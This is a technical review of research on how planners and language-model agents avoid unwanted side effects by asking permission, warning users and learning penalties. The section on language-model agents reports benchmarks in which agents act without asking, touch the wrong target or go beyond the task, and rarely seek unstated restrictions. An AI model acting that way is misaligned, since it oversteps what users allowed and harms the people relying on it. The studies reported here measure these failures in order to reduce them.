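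The paper's shortcut for finding the bottom-row groups works in this example but not in general, because it finds only groups that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose one route changes a door and a rug, another the rug and a box, and a third the door and the box. Any two of these features would form a bottom-row group, but the shortcut finds none. The robot would then conclude, before asking the user anything, that a safe route existed, and the mistake would show only when the linear program failed to produce one. In their larger tests, Zhang and colleagues use the linear program instead of the groups to establish that a safe route exists.

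The researchers tested both heuristics on a 6-by-6 grid with random walls and up to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both asked nearly as few questions as the optimal method, and the slower one came closer. With 14 carpets, the optimal method took 41.41 seconds to choose each question, while the heuristics were much faster. Simpler rules did well only in special cases, such as when most carpets were probably free and the robot could focus on proving that a safe route existed. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the researchers gave the program five seconds to list routes and groups, then let it choose from the incomplete lists. The slower heuristic again came closest to the minimum number of questions, which they calculated using the true answers.

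### What the robot takes for granted

Both papers assume that the robot's model is correct, so the safety guarantee covers only the effects that the model predicts. If the model does not predict that the vase will break, the robot will take the corridor without asking.

The user must also understand the features, as the 2020 paper explicitly assumes. That assumption is reasonable for carpets and boxes that a person has labelled, but not for SIFT's unnamed predicates or for labels the user might misunderstand.

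The robot learns about only one feature from each answer. An owner who minds a dirty carpet in the hall probably minds one in the study, but the robot will ask about both. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that always have the same answer. They also mention permissions that depend on one another, such as leaving interior doors open as long as the front door stays shut. The basic method can't represent these, so if the owner gives permission for each door separately, the robot could still let the cat out.

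The model also can't represent trade-offs between side effects and time. A person might accept a dirty carpet to save an hour but not to save ten seconds, and the labels "free" and "locked" can't express that preference. The minimax-regret method uses the time saved to decide what to ask, but it doesn't require the robot to tell the user how much time a change would save.

Choosing good questions can take a long time. In the worst case, finding the dominating policies requires solving a linear program for every combination of relevant features, which is over a million programs for 20 features. Planning the best sequence of questions is harder still, because each relevant feature can be free, locked or unknown, so 14 features give about 4.8 million situations. The methods can handle a detailed model as long as few of its features are relevant, but a robot that can take many routes past many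 objects may have too many relevant features.

Besides asking direct questions, a planner can try to infer what the user expected. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes learning a penalty for side effects from people's feedback on a robot's behaviour.

### Do language-model agents ask?

A language-model agent carries out tasks on a computer by running commands and calling other programs. It usually has no list of free and locked features and no procedure for finding the relevant ones, so it has to judge when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact, such as which of two files the user means, from asking for permission, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file. Questions about side effects are mostly requests for permission, and recent tests suggest that agents are particularly poor at asking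 for permission.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and software on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. They varied only the wording of each task's instruction, which produced 2,208 prompts. The share of runs in which an agent asked a question ranged from 1.7 to 44.5 per cent. When agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or went further than the task required in between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs.

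The agents asked more often when the instruction didn't make clear which object to change. But they acted almost as often when an action would affect a shared production system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when the same action would affect a contained one (65.5 per cent). Ji and colleagues explain this by noting that a missing target raises an obvious question, while a large potential for damage leaves no gap in the instruction to ask about. Zhang and colleagues' robot doesn't have this weakness, because it asks about a carpet precisely when it has a plan that would dirty it. Most of the models in the test were small, and all of them ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so a more capable agent in ordinary use would probably do better.

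Larger models don't solve the problem. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four sets of supporting software on 48 tasks. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0 per cent of the tasks and obeyed the restrictions 98.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the instructions but still scored the agents against them, completion was 77.5 per cent, but compliance fell to 4.7 per cent.

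Part of that fall is built into the test, since an agent can't knowingly obey a rule that nobody has told it. More importantly, the agents rarely tried to find out what the rules were. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every question the agents asked had received a full answer, by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. Compliance would have risen only to 9.4 per cent. When the goal was missing instead, completion would have risen from 13.8 to 38.0 per cent. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas one without the restrictions can finish the job without noticing that they are missing.

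Models also seem more careful when they judge an action than when they carry one out. Pochampally showed ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and asked whether to proceed. Making the action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models carried out 48 of the same tasks with simulated tools, every one stopped to ask less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but asked the user something in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

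The results were very different when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written policies on when to ask. Those models made the right choice 97.3 to 100 per cent of the time. A list of free and locked changes would therefore probably help a language-model agent as much as a planner, but someone would still have to write it.

Tests show that agents often fail to notice what they don't know. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7 per cent of the database tasks with full information, but only 39.3 per cent when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 per cent and asked about only 14.0 per cent of the gaps. *AppWorld-UL*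 (2026) combines missing information with impossible requests and actions that need approval. The best system succeeded on 48.6 per cent of its 516 tasks.

Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question after 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model matched GPT-5's success on underspecified programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. None of these results shows that a model will ask before it causes a side effect, because the models were rewarded for recovering information that the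 task needed.

### How many questions people will answer

In practice, agents do ask for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it did so to clarify a vague request 13 per cent of the time and to get approval for an action 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

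Users don't always consider their answers carefully. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code's users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 per cent, although experienced users interrupted it more often. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) ranged from reviewing each request closely to approving everything. They were warier of some actions than others, and 69.2 per cent of survey respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files.

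This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to ask as little as possible, since a user who has approved 50 harmless changes may not read the next request. The best moment to ask also depends on what else the agent can do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and can search for missing information themselves. Under the best policy, an agent that has finished everything else chooses between searching again and asking by comparing its number of failed searches with two thresholds. An agent with more independent work left may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can carry on while it waits.

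Systems also differ in how much a user's "yes" permits. In Zhang and colleagues' papers, a free feature stays free, so an owner who agrees to let the robot move a box has allowed it to do so at any point in the task. The system in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) is much stricter. It shows the user the exact action and its consequences, and each confirmation allows the agent to take that action once. If the action or its consequences change, the agent has to ask again. A customer who answers a question about the reason for a cancellation hasn't agreed to the cancellation. The stricter approach leaves less room for misunderstanding, but the user has to answer more questions.

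## Warning the user about changes they did not expect

A user who approves requests without reading them probably won't read a long list of side effects either, and most of the list would be obvious anyway. A user who sends a robot to the study knows that it will leave the hall, but may not know that it will break a vase on the way. If the planner can estimate what the user expects to happen, it can mention only the vase.

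### Finding the surprises

Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, give a measure of surprise that suits STRIPS. Let s_H be the final state the user expects and s_R the final state the robot's plan will produce. Their "goal state divergence" is the set of facts that are true in one of these states but not in the other:

divergence = (s_H \ s_R) ∪ (s_R \ s_H)

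Suppose the owner thinks the robot is narrow enough to pass the vase. The owner expects the trip to end in {in study, vase intact}, but the corridor plan ends in {in study}. The plan has two side effects by Klassen and colleagues' definition, but only the broken vase would surprise the owner.

To calculate s_H, the planner needs an estimate of the user's model and of the plan the user has in mind. If the user's plan is unknown, the planner can calculate the smallest and largest number of differing facts over all pairs of plans. In the house example, the smallest is 0, because the kitchen route would produce no surprise, and the largest is 1. If the smallest were above 0, every available plan would surprise the owner.

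Sikes and colleagues use these limits to redesign the robot's surroundings rather than to issue warnings. In their example, a gardener asks a robot to water some plants and expects it to use a watering can, but the robot uses a hose. The water shatters the hot lamps above the plants, and the greenhouse catches fire. Putting the hose out of reach or covering the lamps could prevent this. Similarly, moving the vase out of the corridor would reduce the largest possible divergence to zero, so the robot would have nothing to warn about.

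### Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

Research on mismatched models began with plans that look odd to the user. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that because the user's model may differ from the planner's, the planner should find the differences that make such a plan look odd and tell the user about them, rather than justify the plan purely in terms of its own model.

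The planner starts with its own model M_R, an estimate M_H of the user's model, and a plan π that is optimal in M_R. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and C*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Each correction adds or removes one item, such as a precondition, an effect, an initial fact or a goal, and must bring the user's model closer to the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this second condition, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model.

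One example is Fetch, a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. To deliver a block, it picks up the block, tucks, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the tucking requirement will think the tuck is pointless. The smallest explanation is a single correction, "moving requires a tucked arm".

The program finds the smallest set of corrections by starting from the user's model and trying sets in order of size until the plan becomes optimal. When the two models differed in ten places, one to three corrections were enough in problems about stacking blocks and driving planetary rovers. In a delivery domain with five differences, the user needed four or five corrections. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

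Several explanations can tie for smallest, but people may not find them equally useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users valued some corrections more than others that were formally equivalent.

### What a warning needs

Klassen and colleagues note in their position paper that model reconciliation doesn't inherently consider side effects. In the robot's house, for example, if the owner thinks the corridor is safe, the corridor plan is already the shortest plan in the owner's model. The smallest explanation is therefore empty, and the robot breaks the vase without saying anything. In the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the process starts with the question "Why plan π?", but an owner who sees nothing odd about the plan has no reason to ask.

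The planner could first compare the final state the user expects with the one its own model predicts. If they differ, it could search for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make it predict the same final state as the planner's. For the corridor plan, the only correction needed is "moving into the corridor breaks the vase". Comparing final states should also take less computation than checking whether a plan is optimal, which Chakraborti and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck in their search, because predicting a final state only requires running through the plan once.

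Sometimes the user's model has no errors. An owner may know that the corridor route breaks the vase, but assume that any sensible robot will go through the kitchen. The final states still differ, so the comparison detects the problem, but the owner needs to be told which route the robot will take.

An unexpected change may also be harmless. The owner won't predict which books come within the robot's reach, and won't care, so the planner still needs weights or a list of other people's goals to prioritise the vase. If the planner wrongly assumes that the owner knows about the vase, it won't warn them.

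### Inferring the goal from the expected outcome

A planner can also treat a mismatch as a clue to what the user wanted. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user doesn't realise that the robot can't climb, and has suggested that it climb a ladder to reach the good leaves.

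They call a stated goal G_H misaligned with the true goal G* if the robot has some plan that achieves G_H but not G*. The robot can't carry out the suggested plan, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model to find the final state S that the user expects. If the plan would give the user everything they want, then

G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S

The robot first looks for a plan that makes everything in S true. If there is one, the robot doesn't need to ask anything. In the house, suppose the owner suggests the corridor, believing it to be safe. Then S is {in study, vase intact}, and the robot can make both true by going through the kitchen. If someone has locked the dining room, it can't, so it asks whether the vase has to stay intact.

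When the robot has to ask about several facts, it estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

P(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π_H) is the cost of the plan the user suggested. C(π_f) is the lowest cost, in the user's model, of any plan that achieves the stated goal plus f. β reflects how consistently people choose low-cost plans. Making tea doesn't require a ladder, so a detour to fetch one suggests that the user wants something the ladder makes possible. The robot first asks the questions that will best help it determine whether it can achieve the whole goal. It stops asking when it has a plan that covers every confirmed fact and every fact it hasn't asked about, or when the user wants something it can't provide.

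Asking "Is that everything you need?" wouldn't work, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being different. A user who wouldn't think to specify that tea should contain water could still easily say whether tea without water is acceptable.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one fact from each goal, and removed some preconditions and delete effects from the simulated user's model. In 13 problems the robot asked no questions. In the hardest rover problem it asked about 29 of 55 facts on average, and in the block-stacking problems it asked about nearly everything. The method protects only facts that the user expects to be true. To protect a fact that should stay false, such as "there is water on the floor", the modeller has to add its opposite as a separate fluent.

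### Inferring expectations from a reward

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to MDPs, where the user states a reward instead of suggesting a plan. It defines an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits some set of states. "Never break the vase" means that the agent must visit states with a broken vase with a frequency of zero, and "reach the study" means that it must visit states in the study with a frequency above zero.

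A user picks a reward because, in their own model, every policy they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates an expectation. Sometimes no reward can fix this. Suppose one switch leads to safety and another to danger, and the user mixes them up. Any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch will look wrong to the user, so searching for the user's "true reward" is pointless, but the expectation "end up safe" is valid in both models.

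The algorithm uses linear programs like those in Zhang and colleagues' work:

1. In the user's model, it finds every state that no optimal policy visits. These go on an "avoid" list, since the user may be counting on the robot to stay out of them.
2. It finds every state that all optimal policies visit and puts these on a "visit" list.
3. In the robot's model, it looks for a policy that satisfies both lists, with a penalty for each violation.
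4. If some violations remain, it asks the user about those states, updates the lists and tries again.

The lists contain many states the user doesn't care about. In the house, the owner's best policy never enters the kitchen, so the kitchen goes on the avoid list along with the broken vase. Before taking the kitchen route, the robot would have to ask whether it may enter the kitchen and the dining room, and perhaps whether it has to pass through the corridor. The goal-alignment method needs no questions here because it compares only final states.

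In five kinds of gridworld, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and the slowest setting took 225 seconds on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of a true one, violated about one to six expectations on average. Zhang and colleagues' minimax-regret method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, but the researchers had marked every feature as unknown, which is the hardest case for it. The new algorithm guarantees no violations, but only if the robot has the correct version of the user's model.

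### When the user's model is uncertain

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that requirement by giving the robot a set of possible user models. It deals with things the user wants but doesn't mention because they seem inevitable. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and looks forward to crossing the river on the way. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and that the quickest route is to take it underground.

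For each possible user model, the program finds the bottlenecks, which are the states that every route to the goal passes through. If the robot can't visit all of them on one trip, the program asks the user which ones they want, choosing what to ask so that the expected number of questions is as small as possible. In tests with simulated users on 8-by-8 grids, this took about 3.2 questions in three of four environments, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck.

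Sikes and Sreedharan (*Do You Even Know What I Want?*, 2026) tested whether language models can do this kind of inference. They gave each of four models a robot's planning problem, a user's mistaken version of it, and the user's plan, then asked for the user's full list of goals. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt had told them to name the goals.

The researchers told models to ask questions, which a fifth language model answered as the user, and the results were mixed. Gemma-4-26B's share of completely correct answers rose from 13 to 42 per cent in block-stacking problems, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 52 to 37 per cent in rover problems. Qwen added goals the user didn't have in 36 per cent of its answers, up from 11 per cent, and the simulated user sometimes gave it false information. In a warning system, an invented goal would cause a false alarm, and a missed goal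 would leave the user without a warning. These models are small, so leading models would probably do better.

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to ordinary use. A model gets only the user's first request and predicts k things the user will expect. Its score is the share of expectations in the user's later feedback that its predictions cover. A larger k makes it easier to score well, but a planner that warned about all k predictions would again give the user a long list.

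### Letting the user choose between plans

All these methods compare facts in a model, so they can't warn about a vase that the model leaves out. A planner can sometimes work around this limit by showing the user several different plans. Nguyen, Do and colleagues developed this approach in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (2012) for users whose preferences the planner doesn't know. Klassen and colleagues point out that a user who knows about an effect missing from the model may avoid it by choosing another plan.

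If the house model has no "vase intact" fluent, an ordinary planner returns only the corridor plan. A diverse planner also returns the kitchen plan, and an owner who remembers the vase can choose that one, although the planner receives no information about the reason for the choice.

A larger set is more likely to include a plan the user likes, but it takes longer to compute and the user may not be able to inspect it all. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for a small set of plans that are as different from one another as possible. They measure difference by the plans' actions, the states the plans pass through, or their causal links, where one action supplies a fact that another needs. The choice of measure matters for side effects because, without a vase fluent, the robot's two plans end in the same state but have no actions in common.

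If the planner has some information about the user's preferences, it can use it to choose the set of plans. A business traveller may say that time matters more than cost without being able to say how much more. The planner can represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible weights and look for a set of plans that covers the likely trade-offs.

Plans can also differ in ways nobody cares about. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) criticises earlier methods for reducing diversity to a single number, which doesn't show a user how two plans differ. It builds its set of plans from features the user has named, so the planner can report that one plan uses the corridor and the other doesn't. The user still has to work out what each plan would do to the vase, and someone who has forgotten the vase will probably pick the shorter route.

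### How people respond to warnings

Weld and Etzioni predicted that users would find constant vigilance annoying in an agent that intervenes, but an agent that keeps interrupting with warnings could be just as annoying. Users may also stop paying attention to the warnings, because people respond less to a signal after meeting it many times, which psychologists call habituation.

Claude Code's users approve 93 per cent of its requests, which may reflect habituation or may only mean that most requests are harmless. If users approved requests regardless of content, they would stop only seven harmful actions in every hundred. Experienced users are more willing to let the agent run without approving each action, which could likewise come from fatigue or from justified trust. They also interrupt it more often, which suggests that at least some of them are still watching. A better test would plant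 harmful requests early and late in a session and compare how many users catch at each stage.

People can also be too cautious. In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people judge a rescue robot's routes using maps that might be out of date. Those who asked for an explanation, which corrected their map, usually judged the route correctly. But about a third of the time, people asked for one even when the route was already the best on their own map. Asking was sensible, because they lost 5 points for an explanation and supposedly 400 for accepting an impossible route. The session covered only 12 maps, which gave people little time to tire of explanations.

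The same study measured how much the cost of a robot's route rises when it avoids surprising people. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the user's map. Routes that already looked right to the user needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

In a separate experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues asked 22 people to explain routes to a teammate with an outdated map. People given no limit mostly listed every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most people gave the smallest sufficient explanation.

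*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which Weld co-wrote, argues that users need practical ways to check an agent's plans before it does something irreversible. In one example, a programming agent fixes a bug but also removes an unrelated feature, which the user may not notice if the proposed change is long and convoluted. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles, similarly holds that showing side effects helps only if users can compare the outcome with what they intended. "Your flight is confirmed" confirms that the task is done but doesn't show whether the booking meets the traveller's requirements. The same applies to warnings from a planner's model or an automatic preview of a computer command. A message such as "this deletes 14 files, including three you edited today" lets the user compare the effects with what they intended.

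## Learning about side effects the model does not show

A planner can warn the owner about a broken vase only if its model predicts the breakage, and many side effects come from things nobody thought to model. In their 2021 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe cases from news reports. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after people in Asia had started using the machines. To avoid such effects, a robot has to learn about them once it is in use.

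### Three gaps in a model

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The shortest path crosses a rug, and the box makes the rug dirty. The robot's model could be flawed in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Gap | What the model contains | What the robot needs |
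|---|---|---|
| Unknown penalty | Where the rug is, but no reason to avoid it | Somebody's opinion of the effect |
| Wrong prediction | A rug that stays clean when the box crosses it | A comparison of the prediction with the result |
| Missing feature | Nothing about the rug | A new feature, and usually a way to sense it |

Designers sometimes accept wrong predictions to save computing time. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement that has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast. A simplified model may keep only the most likely outcome of each action and so ignore the slide. If the robot does slide, it must work out a new plan while standing in the street. The paper's solution is to use the full model for actions that could lead to a dangerous state and the simplified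 one elsewhere, but a person has to specify which states are dangerous.

### Limiting what the robot gives up

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's main method deals with unknown penalties. It has four steps:

1. The robot solves its task as usual, ignoring side effects.
2. It collects feedback about which actions have unwelcome effects.
3. It trains a program to predict the penalty for each action, including actions that nobody has commented on.
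4. It plans again, choosing the plan with the lowest predicted penalty among those that do the task almost as well as the original plan.

The allowance in the last step is called slack. If C(π) is the expected cost of doing the task with policy π, C* is the lowest possible cost, and P(π) is the expected penalty for side effects, the robot has to

minimise P(π), subject to C(π) − C* ≤ δ

where δ is the slack. This is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. The task comes first, and side effects only decide between policies that are good enough at the task. Nobody has to convert minutes of delay into the cost of cleaning a rug, as a weighted sum would require. The part of the model that describes the task also stays as its designers tested it.

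Suppose each move costs 1 and each square of rug that the box crosses carries a penalty of 5.

| Route | Moves | Rug squares crossed | Penalty | Slack at which the robot chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0 or 1 |
| Over one corner | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Round the rug | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 or more |

Once the robot knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the slack it needs to avoid them all. It forbids those actions, solves the task again and subtracts the original cost from the new one, here 16 − 10 = 6. If the rug covers the whole floor, no route remains and the user has to set the slack. A robot following Zhang and colleagues' rules would then refuse the job if the rug was locked, but this one crosses as little of the rug as its slack allows.

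The robot will use up its slack even for a tiny improvement. With a slack of 6, it makes four extra moves to save the last square of rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing users the results of several slack values so they can choose. They also limit the method to side effects that aren't dangerous, because putting the task first would be wrong if the robot might injure someone. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order of priorities depend on the context, so a robot could put speed first in one part of a building and safety first in another. The method worked in simulation and on a mobile robot, but someone still has to define the contexts and decide what matters most in each.

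The lexicographic planner also has a weakness in how it divides the slack among states. In each state, the robot may choose only actions within (1 − γ)δ of the best action for the task, where δ is the total slack and γ is the discount factor. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the robot can protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, and the total slack is also 5. With γ = 0.99, the slack in each state is only 0.05, so the robot never wraps the box and always dirties the rug, even with a perfect model of the penalty. When the researchers applied the slack to the whole journey instead, the robot wrapped the box and kept the rug clean.

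### Approval, corrections, demonstrations and exploration

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of collecting feedback.

| Feedback | What happens | What the robot concludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects actions picked at random | Each rejected action has a fixed penalty | Actions are hard to judge out of context |
| Correction | A person watches the robot and replaces bad actions | Every other action in that state is bad | It needs constant supervision |
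| Demonstration | A person does the task a few times | Any action of its own that differs is bad | It covers only the places the person visits |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives penalties | Each action has the penalty it received | The robot may do damage while learning |

The researchers tested corrections, approval, demonstrations and exploration on a 15-by-15 grid with a box to push, and on another where a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. Corrections needed the least feedback. Strict approval, in which the person rejected every action with a side effect, greatly reduced the damage after 500 answers. Lenient approval did worse because it let mild effects pass. Demonstrations didn't always help, even when the robot received more of them. Exploration worked whether the robot tried a random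 action 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, but it took place in a simulator that already contained the penalties.

The ranking changed when some damage was unavoidable. Strict approval became less useful, because a robot told only "no" about two actions can't tell which does less damage.

In these tests, the robot's input included the type of surface it was on. When the researchers removed that feature, the robot learned less well from every kind of feedback. It could then learn only from whether it was pushing the box, so it received contradictory feedback, because pushing was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. For instance, if a fifth of the floor were rug with a penalty of 5 per square, the robot would learn an average penalty of about 1 for pushing the box anywhere, which would give it no reason to go round the rug. The input still included the robot's position, and a learner that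 used it could have memorised which squares to avoid, but that would stop working as soon as someone moved the rug.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* describes a robot that chooses both where to ask for feedback and which format to request. It groups similar states and asks more about the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks a format based on how informative that format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely it is to get an answer. In four simulated settings, the method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in a room with vases. The method adds the task cost and the penalty with equal weights and has no slack to limit detours. In the vase test, the average task cost rose from 36 to 63, while the cost was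 54.5 for a robot that knew the true penalties.

The simulated users in these experiments answered immediately and without mistakes. With real people, it seems to matter who starts the exchange. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that people working beside a robot gave less feedback when they chose when to give it, but that this feedback was more informative and more responsive to safety violations. A robot that only asks questions may therefore miss moments when its co-worker feels unsafe.

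### Side effects that depend on history

A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through one puddle but may object if it does so all the way across town. The passenger objects to the repetition, and a model that records only the car's position, its speed and what is on the road does not include the number of earlier splashes. A modeller could add fluents such as "has splashed once" and "has splashed twice", but this requires knowing in advance what to count, and it makes the planning problem larger.

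Srivastava and colleagues learn the counting from examples. They use a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between a few numbered nodes according to its inputs. After each action, the inputs are the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car was going fast and whether there were pedestrians near a puddle. At the end of the trip, the controller classifies the side effects as none, mild or severe. A standard statistical procedure adjusts the probabilities of moving between nodes until its classifications fit a set of trips that people have labelled.

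The planner then treats each pair of a controller node and an ordinary state as a single state. It solves a linear program much like Zhang and colleagues', with one limit on the total slack and another on the expected frequency of each type of side effect c:

Σ γᵗ · Pr(side effect c at step t) ≤ α_c

In the box test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as a mild side effect, and dirtying more counted as severe. After training on 75 labelled runs, a four-node controller classified 67 per cent of new runs correctly, and an eight-node controller 91.4 per cent. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated runs with a severe side effect.

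| Task | Ignoring side effects | Lexicographic planner, 20% slack | With controller, 20% slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the box | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Driving | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The lexicographic planner did badly partly because it can't represent history, but it also failed in over 95 per cent of runs when each side effect came from a single action. It did much better in earlier tests. Those tests added up penalties, while these count a run as a failure however small the damage, but that difference probably explains only part of the gap. With 15 per cent slack, the new method found no acceptable plan for the box.

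The controller handles a missing memory better than a missing feature. A person still has to choose the yes-or-no questions, and if none of them is about puddles, the controller cannot count splashes, however many nodes it has.

### Comparing predictions with results

A robot can detect some wrong predictions by checking its surroundings after each action. Suppose its model omits "vase intact" from the delete list for moving into the corridor. The planner predicts {in corridor, vase intact}, but the robot senses only {in corridor}. The robot can then stop, tell the owner and correct the action's description so the planner predicts the breakage next time. This works only if the robot can sense whether the vase is intact.

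A mismatch can occur even when the model is accurate. In a shared house, for example, somebody else may have moved the vase. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends first checking when the robot made its observation and whether it carried out the movement that the planner ordered, because otherwise the robot may "correct" a model that was right. Robots can also jointly cause side effects that none would cause alone. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), several robots block a narrow corridor for people by carrying large shelves through it at the same time. The robots receive one joint penalty, and a program estimates how much each contributed and divides the penalty accordingly.

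Similar feedback helps language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did favours for one another by editing code, sometimes breaking the work of a team that wasn't present. Without feedback, the rate of harmful favours was 43.9 per cent. It fell to 25.5 per cent when an automatic check listed the files that agents had edited before an error appeared, and to 20.7 per cent when the check identified the exact code that had caused it. With this feedback, the agents also did more favours overall. A direct penalty for harm also made them safer, but partly by making them less helpful.

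A planner might try to use its model's uncertainty to warn of risks before it acts. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found this unreliable when important variables were hidden and costs changed abruptly. Signals from the surroundings, such as measured distances to obstacles, were a better guide. This fits the vase example, where a model with no feature for the vase can predict with complete certainty where the robot will end up and still miss the breakage.

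### Learning before anything breaks

Much of this learning happens after the damage, so a robot that finds out about the vase by breaking it can protect only other vases. Approval and corrections can come before the damage if the person foresees the effect, and so can the questions that Zhang and colleagues' robot asks before it moves. Learning in a simulator avoids real damage, but the robot can learn only about harms that someone has already built into the simulator.

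The house itself contains evidence that costs nothing to collect. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people there have presumably been walking round it. The robot can ask which preferences would make the scene in front of it likely:

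p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history, s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, θ is a set of weights for features such as the number of broken vases, and the sum covers everything the person, called Alice, might have done beforehand. The algorithm searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable. It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose the better action.

Suppose Alice would knock over the vase on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 1 per cent if she did. The probability that the vase is still intact after ten trips is 0.001 if she doesn't care and 0.90 if she does, so an intact vase is about 900 times more likely if she cares. After one trip it is only about twice as likely, which is why the method does worse when it assumes too short a history.

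The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its task. Shah and colleagues compared this method with a penalty for any change in the observed features and with relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
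| Moving toy train in the way | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
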